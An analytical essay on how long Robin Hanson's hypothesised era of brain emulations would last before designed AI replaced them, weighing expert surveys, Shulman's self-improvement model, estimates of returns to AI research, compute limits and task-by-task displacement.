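Hanson said in his talk that researchers typically saw no acceleration, which fits the answers from 2012 well but not the later ones. Of the nine answers that mentioned pace, three reported no change, two a slowdown and four a speed-up. Three of those four came in 2015 or 2016, and all three placed the speed-up in the previous few years, when deep neural networks were spreading through the field. An average over twenty years hides a recent change like this. Since then, several subfields, especially language, have advanced much faster than 5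 or 10 per cent every two decades.

### Forecast dates and past progress

Researchers gave much earlier dates when asked directly. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the combined medians as 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. At the pace in Hanson's survey, AI would cover only 7 to 14 per cent of the distance to human-level ability between 2012 and 2040.

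Different samples do not fully explain the gap. One of the four groups polled had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012, and Murray Shanahan gave Hanson his 10 per cent answer at one of those conferences. His answer implies another 180 years of work, while the median attendee who replied to the poll gave even odds by 2040.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reviewed *The Age of Em* in 2016 and accused Hanson of choosing the evidence that suited him. Hanson had set aside careful surveys of many researchers in favour of conversations with a few. Alexander also noticed that Hanson applied a looser standard to emulations. He cited optimistic futurists for his forecast that emulations might arrive in about a century, and had apparently not asked any neuroscientists. This matters because a later date for emulations would shorten the era just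 as much as an earlier date for designed AI.

In a review of AI forecasts, Open Philanthropy likewise objected that Hanson had not chosen his respondents by any objective rule. It thought the best available sample was Müller and Bostrom's group of the hundred most cited living AI scientists. That group's median date for even odds was also 2040, although only 29 per cent of its members replied.

Hanson responded to the review in *Alexander on Age of Em*, calling the scenario's likelihood an auxiliary topic on which he claimed less expertise than on its consequences. He defended his question more fully in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thinks people reason about distant, abstract subjects with simple theories and too much confidence, but notice practical obstacles when they consider something familiar. A researcher who has spent twenty years on one set of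 problems knows which of them remain unsolved, but would rely on a much vaguer picture to predict when AI in general will arrive.

Hanson argued that date forecasts are unreliable because they change with the wording of the question. In one survey, respondents gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do almost everything.

In October 2023, Korzekwa and colleagues found a wider gap in a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and even odds that all occupations could be fully automated by 2116. At least one of these dates must be badly wrong, unless the respondents understood the two questions very differently. This supports Hanson's complaint about date forecasts, but it does not show that answers about past progress are more accurate.

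Hanson also expects progress to come from many small advances, with no single discovery likely to account for most of it. He points to studies of innovation and to the pattern of citations to research papers, which is similar in every academic field. If AI took many decades to get halfway, he argues, it is unlikely to finish in the next five years. He accepts that past progress is a poor guide if the kinds of problems, tools and incentives in the field change. The researchers who told him about a recent speed-up may have been describing such a change.

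AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* gives several possible reasons why the two kinds of answer differ. Human-level AI might be so hard to forecast that the predicted dates are uninformative. Researchers might expect faster progress for reasons that a question about the past doesn't capture, or they might expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce human-level AI without the others.

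The researchers might also think of steady exponential growth as "no acceleration". Suppose a subfield has covered 5 per cent of the distance to human level, and that share doubles every five years. A researcher could truthfully report 5 per cent and a steady rate of growth. The subfield would reach human level in about 22 years, but Hanson's straight-line method would give an estimate of almost four centuries.

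### The same question in a larger survey

AI Impacts put Hanson's question to a larger sample in its 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, asking machine learning researchers what fraction of the distance to human ability their area had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating from 107 usable answers gave a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the result from Hanson's survey. This matched the median date that respondents to the same survey gave when asked directly when human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, so in this sample, asking about past progress did not produce a later forecast.

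Hanson suggested that experience explained the difference, since he had only asked people with at least twenty years in their field. The implied times did rise sharply with experience, from 24 years for researchers with less than ten years in their area to 86 for those with at least ten and 142 for those with at least twenty. But the most experienced group had only eight people, and their median was still well under half of the figure from Hanson's survey. Differences in subfield may explain some of the remaining gap, because the larger survey covered only machine learning and had no respondents from analogical reasoning or knowledge representation.

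Researchers with long careers may understand the obstacles better, but they may also report lower average rates of progress because most of the progress happened recently. Two thirds of the respondents in 2016 said progress in their area had sped up. If the speed-up continues, the answers from newer researchers are the better guide.

The table shows the era lengths that Hanson's formula gives for these estimates, with one doubling a month and no adjustments. One column uses his assumption that emulations arrive when designed AI is halfway to human level. The other uses an arrival date of 2120, which fits his guess of about a century. The people who ran the surveys did not forecast these lengths.

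| Evidence for designed AI's arrival | Years from 2020 | Era if emulations arrive halfway | Era if emulations arrive in 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | 372 | 12 months | 18 months |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 142 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 86 | 3 months | None |
| 2016 survey, all answers | 36 | 36 days | None |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 24 | 24 days | None |
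| Müller and Bostrom poll | 20 | 20 days | None |

The assumption that emulations arrive halfway obscures much of the disagreement, because it implies an era of some length whichever survey is right. If emulations instead arrive on a fixed date, only the two longest estimates leave time for an era of emulations.

Hanson became less certain about the order. When he made the ten-month calculation, he said emulations would come before designed AI even if they took many centuries to arrive. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written after the release of GPT-3, an early large language model, he gave a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI of any kind. He thought emulations were only "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to get there first. His forecast therefore includes a substantial chance that there will be no emulation era.

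### Which subfields designed AI needs

Forecasters need a rule for combining answers about separate subfields into one date for designed AI. Hanson uses the typical subfield, but the answers he collected range from constraint satisfaction, which had passed human level before the twenty years began, to explanation, which would need more than 4,000 years at its past pace. The slowest subfields determine the date if designed AI has to match people at everything, but some of them may hardly matter if it only has to take over most paid work.

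Peter McCluskey (2016), in *AGI Timelines*, points out that a "subfield" can be either a task that AI has to perform, such as vision or language, or a method, such as genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection. Hanson's list includes both kinds. The median is reasonable for tasks, though the slower ones might deserve extra weight. But one successful method can make the others obsolete, so slow progress in most methods is weak evidence about when AI will arrive.

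Hanson had asked people to judge their subfield as researchers defined it twenty years earlier, because he feared they would otherwise redefine it around whatever had since worked well. McCluskey agrees that some later changes of direction were fads, but thinks others came from a better understanding of the problem. He expects many of the old subfields to be dead ends.

McCluskey declined to take a side in the dispute between Hanson and Alexander. The forecasting experts he consulted, Philip Tetlock and Nate Silver, advise against relying only on rigorous polls or always trusting the record of past cases, so he was glad to have both kinds of evidence. He did defend Hanson against Alexander's complaint that Hanson dismissed the effect of more research funding by citing a single study of agriculture. McCluskey found that the book also cites a study of total research spending in 30 countries.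 He was unsure how far that study supports Hanson's view, and it does not address the bolder claim that AI research will slow relative to the economy.

McCluskey also questions whether *s* would stay below 2. He cites an estimate that a rise of 40 IQ points makes a country about 50 per cent more productive, and he expects intelligence to matter more in AI research than in most other work. An economy that copied its most capable people could therefore more than double the pace of AI research. Cheaper training data and experiments on emulations might speed it up further.

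Overall, he gave Hanson "maybe a 15% chance" of being basically right about the timing of designed AI, given Hanson's assumptions about emulations. He still thought the book worthwhile if an emulation-dominated world lasted even one subjective decade. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective decade passes in less than four days. For the era to last that long, Hanson's formula requires designed AI to be just under two years away when emulations arrive.

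## Models of emulated researchers speeding up AI development

The critics who expected designed AI to follow emulations within hours thought its developers could put fast copies of the best researchers to work on it. Hanson restated their calculation to answer it. Until recently, about a thousand researchers of average quality worked on AI at any one time. Once emulations are cheap, a project could run a million copies of top researchers, each a hundred times as good as the average and thinking a million times as fast as a human. Research effort would rise a hundred billion times, and three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second. The gains from building designed AI first would persuade someone to pay for the project. Even if this estimate is a million times too short, the era would last about a day.

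### Shulman's model of a self-improving project

Carl Shulman had worked out a more careful version in 2008. His essay *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* was part of a debate among Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues about how suddenly AI would advance. Shulman considers a project that can run an emulation for less than a skilled worker's wages, so that copying one of its own engineers costs less than hiring someone new. The copy can study unfamiliar subjects at high speed, and the project can then duplicate the trained copy. At that point, hardware rather than the supply of experts limits further progress.

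The model has three quantities:

- *s* is the stock of knowledge, measured as the researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulation software.
- *h* is the amount of hardware the project has, which stays fixed in the short run.
- *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. It rises as knowledge accumulates.

Knowledge grows at the rate at which emulated researchers work:

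ds/dt = h · e(s)

Shulman did not specify how *e* depends on *s*. A simple choice is to make *e* proportional to s^a, so that each doubling of knowledge multiplies the software's efficiency by 2^a. The table applies this to a hypothetical project that starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for 10,000 emulated researchers.

| Value of *a* | First doubling of knowledge | Second | Third | Long-run result |
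|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months | Growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | Steady doubling |
| 1.5 | 7.0 months | 5.0 months | 3.5 months | Infinite after 24 months |

When *a* is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the workforce. When *a* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the last until the software reaches some physical limit.

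Shulman emphasized hardware most, arguing that a tenfold increase in *h* could turn slow progress into an immediate explosion. With a power function, extra hardware cannot turn slowing growth into runaway growth, but it shortens every interval in proportion. If the hypothetical project suddenly had 1,000 times as much hardware, it could run ten million researchers, and the runaway case would reach its limit in under 18 hours. Even with *a* at 0.5, where growth keeps slowing, the first doubling would take about seven hours and the software would become some 500 times as efficient within a year, enough to transform the project's workforce.

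Shulman expected the hardware to be easy to get. A government that learned of the project could seize it and give it a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies. Hanson had predicted that regulators and customers would take months or years to accept emulated workers. Shulman replied that a secretive firm could sell music, games and books over the internet without saying who made them, and spend the income on computing.

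The two also disagreed about how long the gains would last. Hanson expected engineers to find several orders of magnitude of efficiency easily, mostly through many small improvements, after which further gains would be hard to find. In the model, that means *a* starts high and falls. Shulman thought the first burst would be enough, because a few thousand people of mixed ability had already made substantial progress without this help.

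All of this concerns emulation software. Concluding that designed AI would arrive just as quickly means also assuming that emulated researchers can work on it and that their extra years of work would shorten the job in proportion. If a thousand researchers needed 150 years, the job would take 150,000 researcher-years, which ten million emulations could supply in five and a half days. But researchers often need one another's results before they can continue, so ten million researchers working for five days may achieve much less than a thousand working for 150 years.

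Better emulation software would also make emulations harder to replace. If emulations became a thousand times cheaper to run, a designed system that could have undercut the first ones might be far too expensive to compete.

### Hanson's four replies

Hanson's first reply to the "hours later" objection is that the economy would have to grow a great deal before anyone could afford a million emulations running a million times as fast as a human. Because cost rises with speed, such a team would cost at least as much as a trillion emulations running at human speed.

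Some rough arithmetic makes his reply more precise. Suppose the era began with eight billion emulated workers, about as many as there are people today. The economy would need seven doublings to run a trillion emulations working on AI if all emulations did that work, and nearly fourteen if only one in a hundred did. In Hanson's basic case, designed AI arrives after ten doublings.

He also argues that fast researchers would speed up other fields. Only fields that depend heavily on slow physical processes would lag, and those that depend on them moderately could compensate by spending more. AI research would therefore gain only a modest lead over innovation in general, and the number of economic doublings before designed AI would hardly change.

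This reply assumes that the economy speeds up as much as its researchers do. If most research ran a thousand times faster while factories still took a month to copy themselves, each doubling of the economy would include many steps of innovation instead of one. Designed AI could then arrive after very few doublings, even if AI research advanced no faster than other research.

It also assumes that employers would not move a much larger share of researchers into AI. Recent history suggests that they might. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, many times faster than the world economy. Hanson thinks such investments bring limited rewards. He argues that if doubling the number of researchers doubled useful innovation, countries that spent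 more on research would grow much faster, but most studies find at best a modest effect.

Third, Hanson argues that the objection exaggerates the value of copying the best people. Some researchers publish far more than others, but part of the difference comes from luck and choosing the right problem. Young copies of the same people, assigned to other problems, would not all repeat the success. He allows that ability varies more in pure mathematics, which contributes little to innovation overall. But even without the hundredfold quality advantage, the objection's estimate of the time needed for three centuries of research rises only from a tenth of a second to about ten seconds.

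He also replies that extra researchers bring diminishing returns. Doubling the number of researchers may double the number of papers without doubling useful progress, and much innovation comes from people who are not researchers. He says that where economists have measured the relationship, progress grows more like the square root of the number of researchers.

### What the square root leaves of the objection

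Even if progress grows only as the square root of research labour, a million times as much labour produces a thousand times as much progress, which shortens 150 years of research to about 55 days. Hanson did not publish this figure or the others in the table. They come from applying his square-root relation to the 150 years that remain in his basic case.

| Increase in research labour | Increase in progress | Time for 150 years of research |
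|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.7 years |
| 32,400 times | 180 times | 10 months |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 55 days |
| 100 billion times | 316,000 times | 4 hours |

Under the hundred-billion-fold increase that the objection assumes, designed AI does arrive a few hours after emulations. Hanson's case therefore depends on how much the labour would cost and how employers would divide it between fields.

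The number of emulations needed depends on how many researchers produced the past rate of progress. To finish in ten months, a field that once had a thousand researchers would need 32 million emulations at human speed, or 0.4 per cent of a workforce of eight billion. An emulation economy could easily spare that many. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), perhaps hundreds of thousands of people now do AI software research of some kind. If the past rate had taken 300,000 researchers, the same proportional increase would require almost ten billion emulations, more than the whole workforce. The answers in Hanson's survey describe a period when the field was smaller, so the lower figure is probably closer to the number needed.

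The 55-day figure is based on the assumption that all 150 years of research are equally hard. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence from farming, semiconductors and other industries that steady progress requires ever more researchers. If the AI workforce would have doubled every 15 years along with the economy, and progress would have slowed without those extra people, the last year of research would need about a thousand times as much labour as the first. If research speed rises with the square root of team size, a fixed team a million times the original size would then take about 16 months to finish the research. A team that started at that size and doubled every month would take a little over five months.

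Speeding up emulated researchers has an advantage over adding copies that a count of researcher-years misses. One fast researcher can build on each result before starting the next piece of work, while a million people working at once duplicate effort and wait for one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who was Hanson's main opponent in the 2008 debate, stressed this advantage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Researchers who think a million times as fast get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he found it implausible that they would still need the usual number of calendar months to design the next generation of computer chips.

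In Davidson and Houlden's model (*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, 2025), having thirty times as many researchers speeds up software progress 2.8 times (30 to the power of 0.3), while making each researcher think thirty times faster speeds it up 5.5 times (30 to the power of 0.5). They chose the lower exponent for adding researchers without good evidence about how much effort is wasted when researchers work in parallel.

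If those exponents held over a much wider range, the form of a million-fold increase in labour would matter a great deal:

- A million times as many researchers at human speed would finish 150 years of research in 2.4 years.
- A thousand times as many, each thinking a thousand times as fast, would take about seven months.
- The original number, each thinking a million times as fast, would take 55 days.

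If cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson assumes, the three teams cost about the same, so a project in a hurry would choose the fastest one. But even the fastest researchers would have to wait for slow physical experiments.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Since 2025, several researchers have asked whether progress would speed up or die away if designed AI systems did all AI research, a question close to Shulman's. They have more evidence than he had, because AI software has a record of measurable improvement.

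Forethought uses a toy model to explain whether AI progress would speed up or fizzle out. In the model, AI researchers write papers that let a fixed stock of hardware run more researchers. It starts with one researcher writing one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows and fizzles out. If the second doubling takes three papers instead, it lasts 1.5 months. Each later doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency in the model would become infinite after eight months.

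The outcome depends on how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, which Forethought calls *r*. This is the same quantity as *a* in the power-function version of Shulman's model, and the threshold is again 1. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated *r* at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

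Davidson and Houlden start from the image-recognition figure and adjust it for a company whose AI systems have replaced all its researchers.

| Adjustment | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
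| Researchers get no larger computers on which to find new methods | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, so either outcome is possible. Several of the adjustments are guesses, and each is large enough to move the estimate across, or close to, the threshold between the two outcomes.

They combine this range with a guess that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, most likely about 8 times. They also allow for limits on how good software can become. Their simulations give a roughly 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would. They do not expect thirty years of progress in one year without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

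Hanson's basic case, in which 150 years of research take ten months, is far outside that range. The comparison is inexact because Davidson and Houlden measure progress in recent years, when AI advanced much faster than Hanson's respondents reported. They also hold computing power constant, whereas the economy in Hanson's scenario doubles every month. Still, if limited hardware slows research as much as Davidson and Houlden suppose, emulated researchers might take longer than Hanson estimated.

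Cunningham and colleagues calibrated a similar model with data from today's AI companies. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points, and each further doubling takes about twice as much research effort. For AI to sustain the acceleration without more people or hardware, a 4.5-point gain must double the effective research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

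The gain so far appears to be smaller. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the score of Anthropic's publicly released models rose by 16 points. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, a compounded gain of 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but expect the gain per point to be rising. In a METR note (2026), two of the nine economists behind the model called its calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

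However, an emulation era could be short without runaway growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes self-amplifying progress, where each improvement leads to a larger one, from progress that is fast for other reasons. A sudden million-fold increase in research labour is one such reason, and the 55-day calculation includes no feedback.

### Computing power and experiments

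AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If the number of researchers grows but the number of experiments does not, each researcher can run fewer of them. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the contribution to research and labour for the rest. Allowing for this cuts the return on extra labour by about two thirds, to below 1, so a software-only explosion would die out.

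Forethought is more optimistic about ways around the limit. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. They also shorten training runs, which can otherwise take months for each new generation of AI.

Nobody has yet established how far researchers' labour can replace computing power, for example by making do with fewer or smaller experiments. Cunningham and Whitfill's group suggests testing this directly by having AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but admits that the test would be expensive.

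Good algorithmic ideas may be of little use until larger computers are available. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic advances helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version of their model, better algorithms improve an AI system only up to a limit set by the computing power available to train it. A vast team of researchers could then produce decades' worth of ideas in a few weeks and see little benefit until factories built more hardware.

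Progress may also stop early because research has several parts. If a training program spends half its time on each of two processes, making one of them infinitely fast only doubles the overall speed. A feedback loop that improves one part can therefore look explosive for a while and then stall.

### From AI researchers to emulated ones

Some limits on today's automated research would not apply to emulations. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, respond to complaints that AI agents pick only the low-hanging fruit by comparing the agents to robots that help with a harvest. People still have to do the work that AI does badly, such as choosing which problems to work on. An emulation of a good researcher could do whatever the original could, so emulated teams would not have to wait for humans to do that work.

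Estimates of *r* apply less well to emulations. When engineers make training more efficient, they can use the savings to build a more capable AI system. A more efficient emulator runs the same mind faster or with less computing power, but does not make it cleverer. If we leave out Davidson and Houlden's two upward adjustments for capability and keep their two adjustments for fixed hardware, *r* falls from 1.7 to about 0.6 before any allowance for worsening returns. The adjustment for larger computers may not apply to emulations, since a brain stays the same size. Without it, *r* is close to 1. These are rough guesses from image-recognition data, as nobody has a record of progress in emulation software, but they give less support for a runaway loop than the estimates for designed AI.

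Emulated researchers working on designed AI would not form that kind of loop at first, because designed AI would contribute nothing to its own development until it could do useful research. Until then, the emulations would do the work human researchers do now, in larger numbers and at higher speeds. Their progress would depend on how many the economy could run and how much an extra researcher added. The value of *r* for designed AI would start to matter only near the end of the era.

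Today's estimates of self-sustaining AI progress usually leave out growth in hardware. Cunningham and colleagues omit the loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra output is used to build more computers, because they expect it to work more slowly than software research. In an economy that doubled every month, this loop would be fast. The same factories would supply hardware for new emulated researchers and for their experiments, so a shortage of computing power that stopped a software-only explosion would ease each month.

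The supply of hardware might still set a minimum length for the era. Suppose designed AI needed a thousand times as much training hardware as the world could spare when emulations arrived. If the share of hardware available for training stayed the same, the world's total hardware would have to double ten times, however many researchers there were. At one doubling a month that would take ten months, which happens to match Hanson's estimate.

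## Arguments about how designed AI would replace emulations

Designed AI can end an emulation era only after someone builds it and employers come to prefer it to emulations. Either step could be the slow one. Developers might build a capable system within weeks and then wait years for it to spread to every kind of work, or they might take decades to build one that replaces emulations within a month. Hanson's ten-month estimate covers only the first step, and it makes little allowance for the possibility that brain research could speed up that step.

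### A short cut through the brain

A project to emulate a human brain would produce useful partial results long before it produced a working emulation, because scanning and modelling improve gradually and some parts of the brain are easier to reach or understand than others. Researchers might first build a model of one type of neuron that stays accurate for days, copy a small piece of cortex, or work out how connections change during learning. An emulation has to get nearly all of this right because it must behave as one particular person would, while AI developers need only the parts that make a system more capable. This supports Bostrom's expectation that neuromorphic AI would come before even a crude emulation.

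Emulation researchers would probably make the short cut to AI easier by trying to save themselves work. If they cannot measure how some part of a neuron behaves, they can use machine learning to train a substitute until the whole model performs well. Finding a substitute that works is much easier than finding the mechanism a human brain uses. The result might be good AI even though it would be a poor emulation, perhaps passing for a person for thirty seconds before its artificial learning rules made its behavior drift.

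Even if the first emulation came before any of this paid off, neuromorphic AI might follow soon after, because researchers could record every cell of a running emulation, switch off any part and replay the same moment as often as they liked. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, answered a version of this argument from Rafal Smigrodzki, a fellow member of a futurist mailing list. Smigrodzki thought that a brain organises itself from a few principles, which take up far less information than the memories they produce, so anyone who found those principles could build a generic mind without copying a person. He mentioned brain–machine interfaces as evidence that the brain has separable parts, since a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb.

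The human genome gives his view some support. It holds less than a gigabyte of data, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot specify most of them individually. But a short program can still be very hard to understand.

### Brains as tangled code

Hanson asked Smigrodzki to imagine receiving dozens of decades-old financial programs that do similar jobs, but only as object code, the instructions a machine executes, without the readable source code that programmers write. Hanson argued that extracting a generic financial program from them would be very hard. Smigrodzki objected that brains learn and old financial programs do not. Hanson replied that old statistical programs do learn from data and would pose the same problem. He added that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than ordinary software or rely on only a few principles. Emulation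 avoids the problem because nobody has to understand the code to copy it.

In a later essay, *How Does Brain Code Differ*, Hanson suggests why brains might be so hard to take apart. Programmers usually add a function by writing new code in an empty file and limiting its connections to the rest of the program. This makes software modular, so a change in one place forces few changes elsewhere. Evolution couldn't start afresh in this way, because brain tissue uses scarce space and energy and evolution never separated software from hardware. It could add an ability only by growing more tissue, deleting something old or organising existing tissue more efficiently. Hanson thinks that, over eons, this produced code that is general, robust to damage and slow to decay, but hard to split into pieces that work alone.

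This differs from the "spaghetti" in his email, which is a programmers' term for badly organised code. In the essay, he describes brains as better organised than software but less modular. The change somewhat weakens his reply to Smigrodzki, because a well-organised brain contains ideas that AI designers would want if they could extract them.

Hanson also claims that ordinary software "rots", becoming harder to change each time programmers adapt it. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) objected that Hanson had offered no mechanism for this. He cited the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which had 20 million lines of code, more than 14,000 contributors, and was still growing. Hanson's essay does offer a mechanism, but the Linux example suggests that careful teams can keep large software useful for a long time. If so, designed AI is at less of a disadvantage in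 the stable, long-lasting jobs that Hanson assigns to brains.

A bigger difficulty is that the essay mostly compares brains with handwritten code. It mentions only briefly that statistical analysis of large datasets generates some software, yet today's leading AI systems get most of their abilities from such training. Their developers choose an overall design and a learning method, and training then sets billions of densely connected values. These developers could use a better learning rule or wiring plan from the brain without extracting a working module.

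The short cut works only if some mechanism accounts for a large part of human ability and researchers can identify it and make it work in an artificial system. Hanson's case requires that nobody finds such a mechanism, even when emulated researchers can spend subjective decades experimenting on running brains. He doubts that single ideas ever matter so much. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, quotes him as saying that in nine years of AI research he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference over another. Those nine years ended in 1993, long before the rise of deep learning.

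Emulations of small animals could provide an early test. The short cut would look much more likely if engineers improved an unrelated AI system with a learning mechanism taken from an emulated fly or mouse. If the emulations' parts stopped working whenever engineers separated them, Hanson's view would look stronger.

The timing of a discovery matters as well as its size. Suppose a discovery in brain research cuts the remaining work on designed AI to a fifth. If this happens just before emulations arrive, Hanson's 150 years of remaining work fall to 30, and the era shrinks from ten months to two. If it happens four months into the era, 90 years of work remain, which the discovery reduces to 18, and the era lasts a little over five months in total.

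### Replacing emulations one task at a time

A cost-conscious employer will replace an emulation with designed AI once the AI can do the same job for less money. Hanson's article for IEEE Spectrum compares tasks to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea, with the shore marking the tasks that people and machines do equally well. Where the land just above the shore is a wide plateau, a small rise floods it all, and machines take over many tasks at once. Emulations would displace humans in this way because they would be about as good as humans at most tasks. Designed AI would probably displace emulations more gradually, because their strengths differ more than those of emulations and humans.

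In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) cites historical evidence for gradual change: computers improved exponentially for seventy years, while machines displaced workers at a modest, fairly constant rate. Hanson explains that jobs differ enormously in how much computing power they need, so each large improvement in computers lets machines do only a few more jobs. Emulations would also be harder to displace than humans because they would run on the same hardware as designed AI and benefit from every improvement in it. The first emulations might still be easy to undercut, since *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that they would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run.

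An invented example shows how the date of takeover depends on how takeover is measured. Emulations earn 55 per cent of their pay from routine office work, 30 per cent from engineering and 15 per cent from management. At first, designed AI costs twice as much as an emulation for office work, 8 times as much for engineering and 64 times as much for management. Its costs halve every three months, while those of emulations stay fixed. Employers switch to designed AI for each kind of work as soon as the costs are equal, and they buy the same amount of each kind throughout.

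| Month | Tasks that designed AI does | Designed AI's share of pay | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% | Emulations |
| 3 | Office work | 55% | Emulations |
| 6 | Office work | 38% | Emulations |
| 9 | Office work, engineering | 74% | Emulations |
| 12 | Office work, engineering | 59% | Emulations |
| 15 | Office work, engineering | 42% | Emulations |
| 18 | All three | 100% | Designed AI |

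Designed AI does most of the work by volume from month 3 and most of the tasks from month 9, but it does not manage anything until month 18. Its share of pay rises above half three times and falls back twice, because the work it has taken over keeps getting cheaper. If employers instead spent a fixed amount on each task and bought more as the price fell, its share of pay would climb in steps from 55 to 85 to 100 per cent. Even defining the era as the time when emulations do "most paid work" can therefore give different end dates, depending on whether one measures the work or the pay.

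Management comes last here because Hanson expects brains to keep the broad jobs at the top of organisations. In *How Does Brain Code Differ*, he assigns narrow and fast-changing jobs to artificial software and says brains have an advantage in jobs that involve coordinating with many others. Each also has an advantage where its own kind already does the neighbouring jobs.

Control can also mean ownership. Hanson calls a world "dominated" by robots if they do most of the work and make most of the concrete decisions, even if humans still choose the broad policies. Bryan Caplan objects at Econlib that such robots would dominate humans no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. If humans owned every firm in the example, they would keep control in Caplan's sense throughout, including in month 18. According to Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan expects emulations to own nothing,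 while Hanson thinks the share of income that humans control would slowly fall.

### How long emulations could keep some of the work

Hanson has since argued that emulations might keep many jobs long after designed AI had taken most jobs. People still walk, although cars and trains are faster, and they still build with wood and wear cotton. Cities are ten thousand years old, yet only about half of people live in them. An old technology survives when the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies between uses. Mental work is extremely varied, and so are the programs that might do it, so Hanson expects a gradual change.

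His rule gives numbers if we assume that designed AI's cost advantage follows a bell curve across tasks, on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the share of tasks that emulations would keep. The advantage typically differs from its average by a factor of ten (one standard deviation) in one column and by a factor of a hundred in the other.

| Average cost advantage of designed AI | Emulations' share, tenfold variation | Emulations' share, hundredfold variation |
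|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 16% | 31% |
| 100 times | 2% | 16% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 7% |

If the relative cost of designed AI halved every three months, its cost advantage would grow tenfold about every ten months. Twenty months after their share of tasks fell below half, emulations would do 2 per cent of tasks in one case and 16 per cent in the other. If the economy doubled every month, it would double twenty times in those twenty months, twice as many times as Hanson estimates for the whole era of emulations.

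Hanson accepts that some new technologies come to dominate, such as asphalt roads, which carry far more traffic than gravel ones, and air conditioning, which most buildings in rich, hot places have. He thinks such technologies usually depend on one or a few key innovations, whereas varied technologies build up from many small ones. He considers it "crazy" to expect a single team to invent general AI in one step, because progress in computer science has not come in unusually large jumps.

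Horses are a harder case for him. They pulled ploughs, carts, cabs and guns, and the engines that replaced them improved through many small steps. Even so, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. At one doubling every 15 years, the economy doubles fewer than three times in those 40 years. If it doubled monthly instead, a replacement that took as many doublings would be over in less than three months.

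Horses lost partly because their bodies could not improve as engines did, and in that respect they are more like human workers than like emulations. But emulations might, like horses, have too little variety. Under Hanson's rule, a technology with little internal variety is less likely to hold a lasting share, and in his own scenario most emulations are copies of about a thousand people. All of them would use computing power to simulate a brain's cells, including any detail that a particular job did not need. If designed AI avoided that computation, it would have the same advantage in every task.

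Tomasik cites a stronger principle from ecology, that a species with even a slight edge over a competitor will dominate in the long term. He applies it to humans and machines, but it would also apply to emulations and designed AI if they competed for exactly the same work. Ecologists also find that species can coexist by living in different ways, which is similar to Hanson's expectation that emulations and designed AI would do different jobs. The disagreement is therefore about whether designed AI would remain a collection of specialised tools or become able to learn any job.

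These considerations made Hanson much more confident in his book. He had written that he expected it to usefully inform at least 5 per cent of future situations, and he now gave it an 80 per cent chance of being a useful guide. However, he thought the book would remain relevant even if emulations earned only 10 per cent of world income, so the 80 per cent is not a forecast of an era in which emulations do most paid work.

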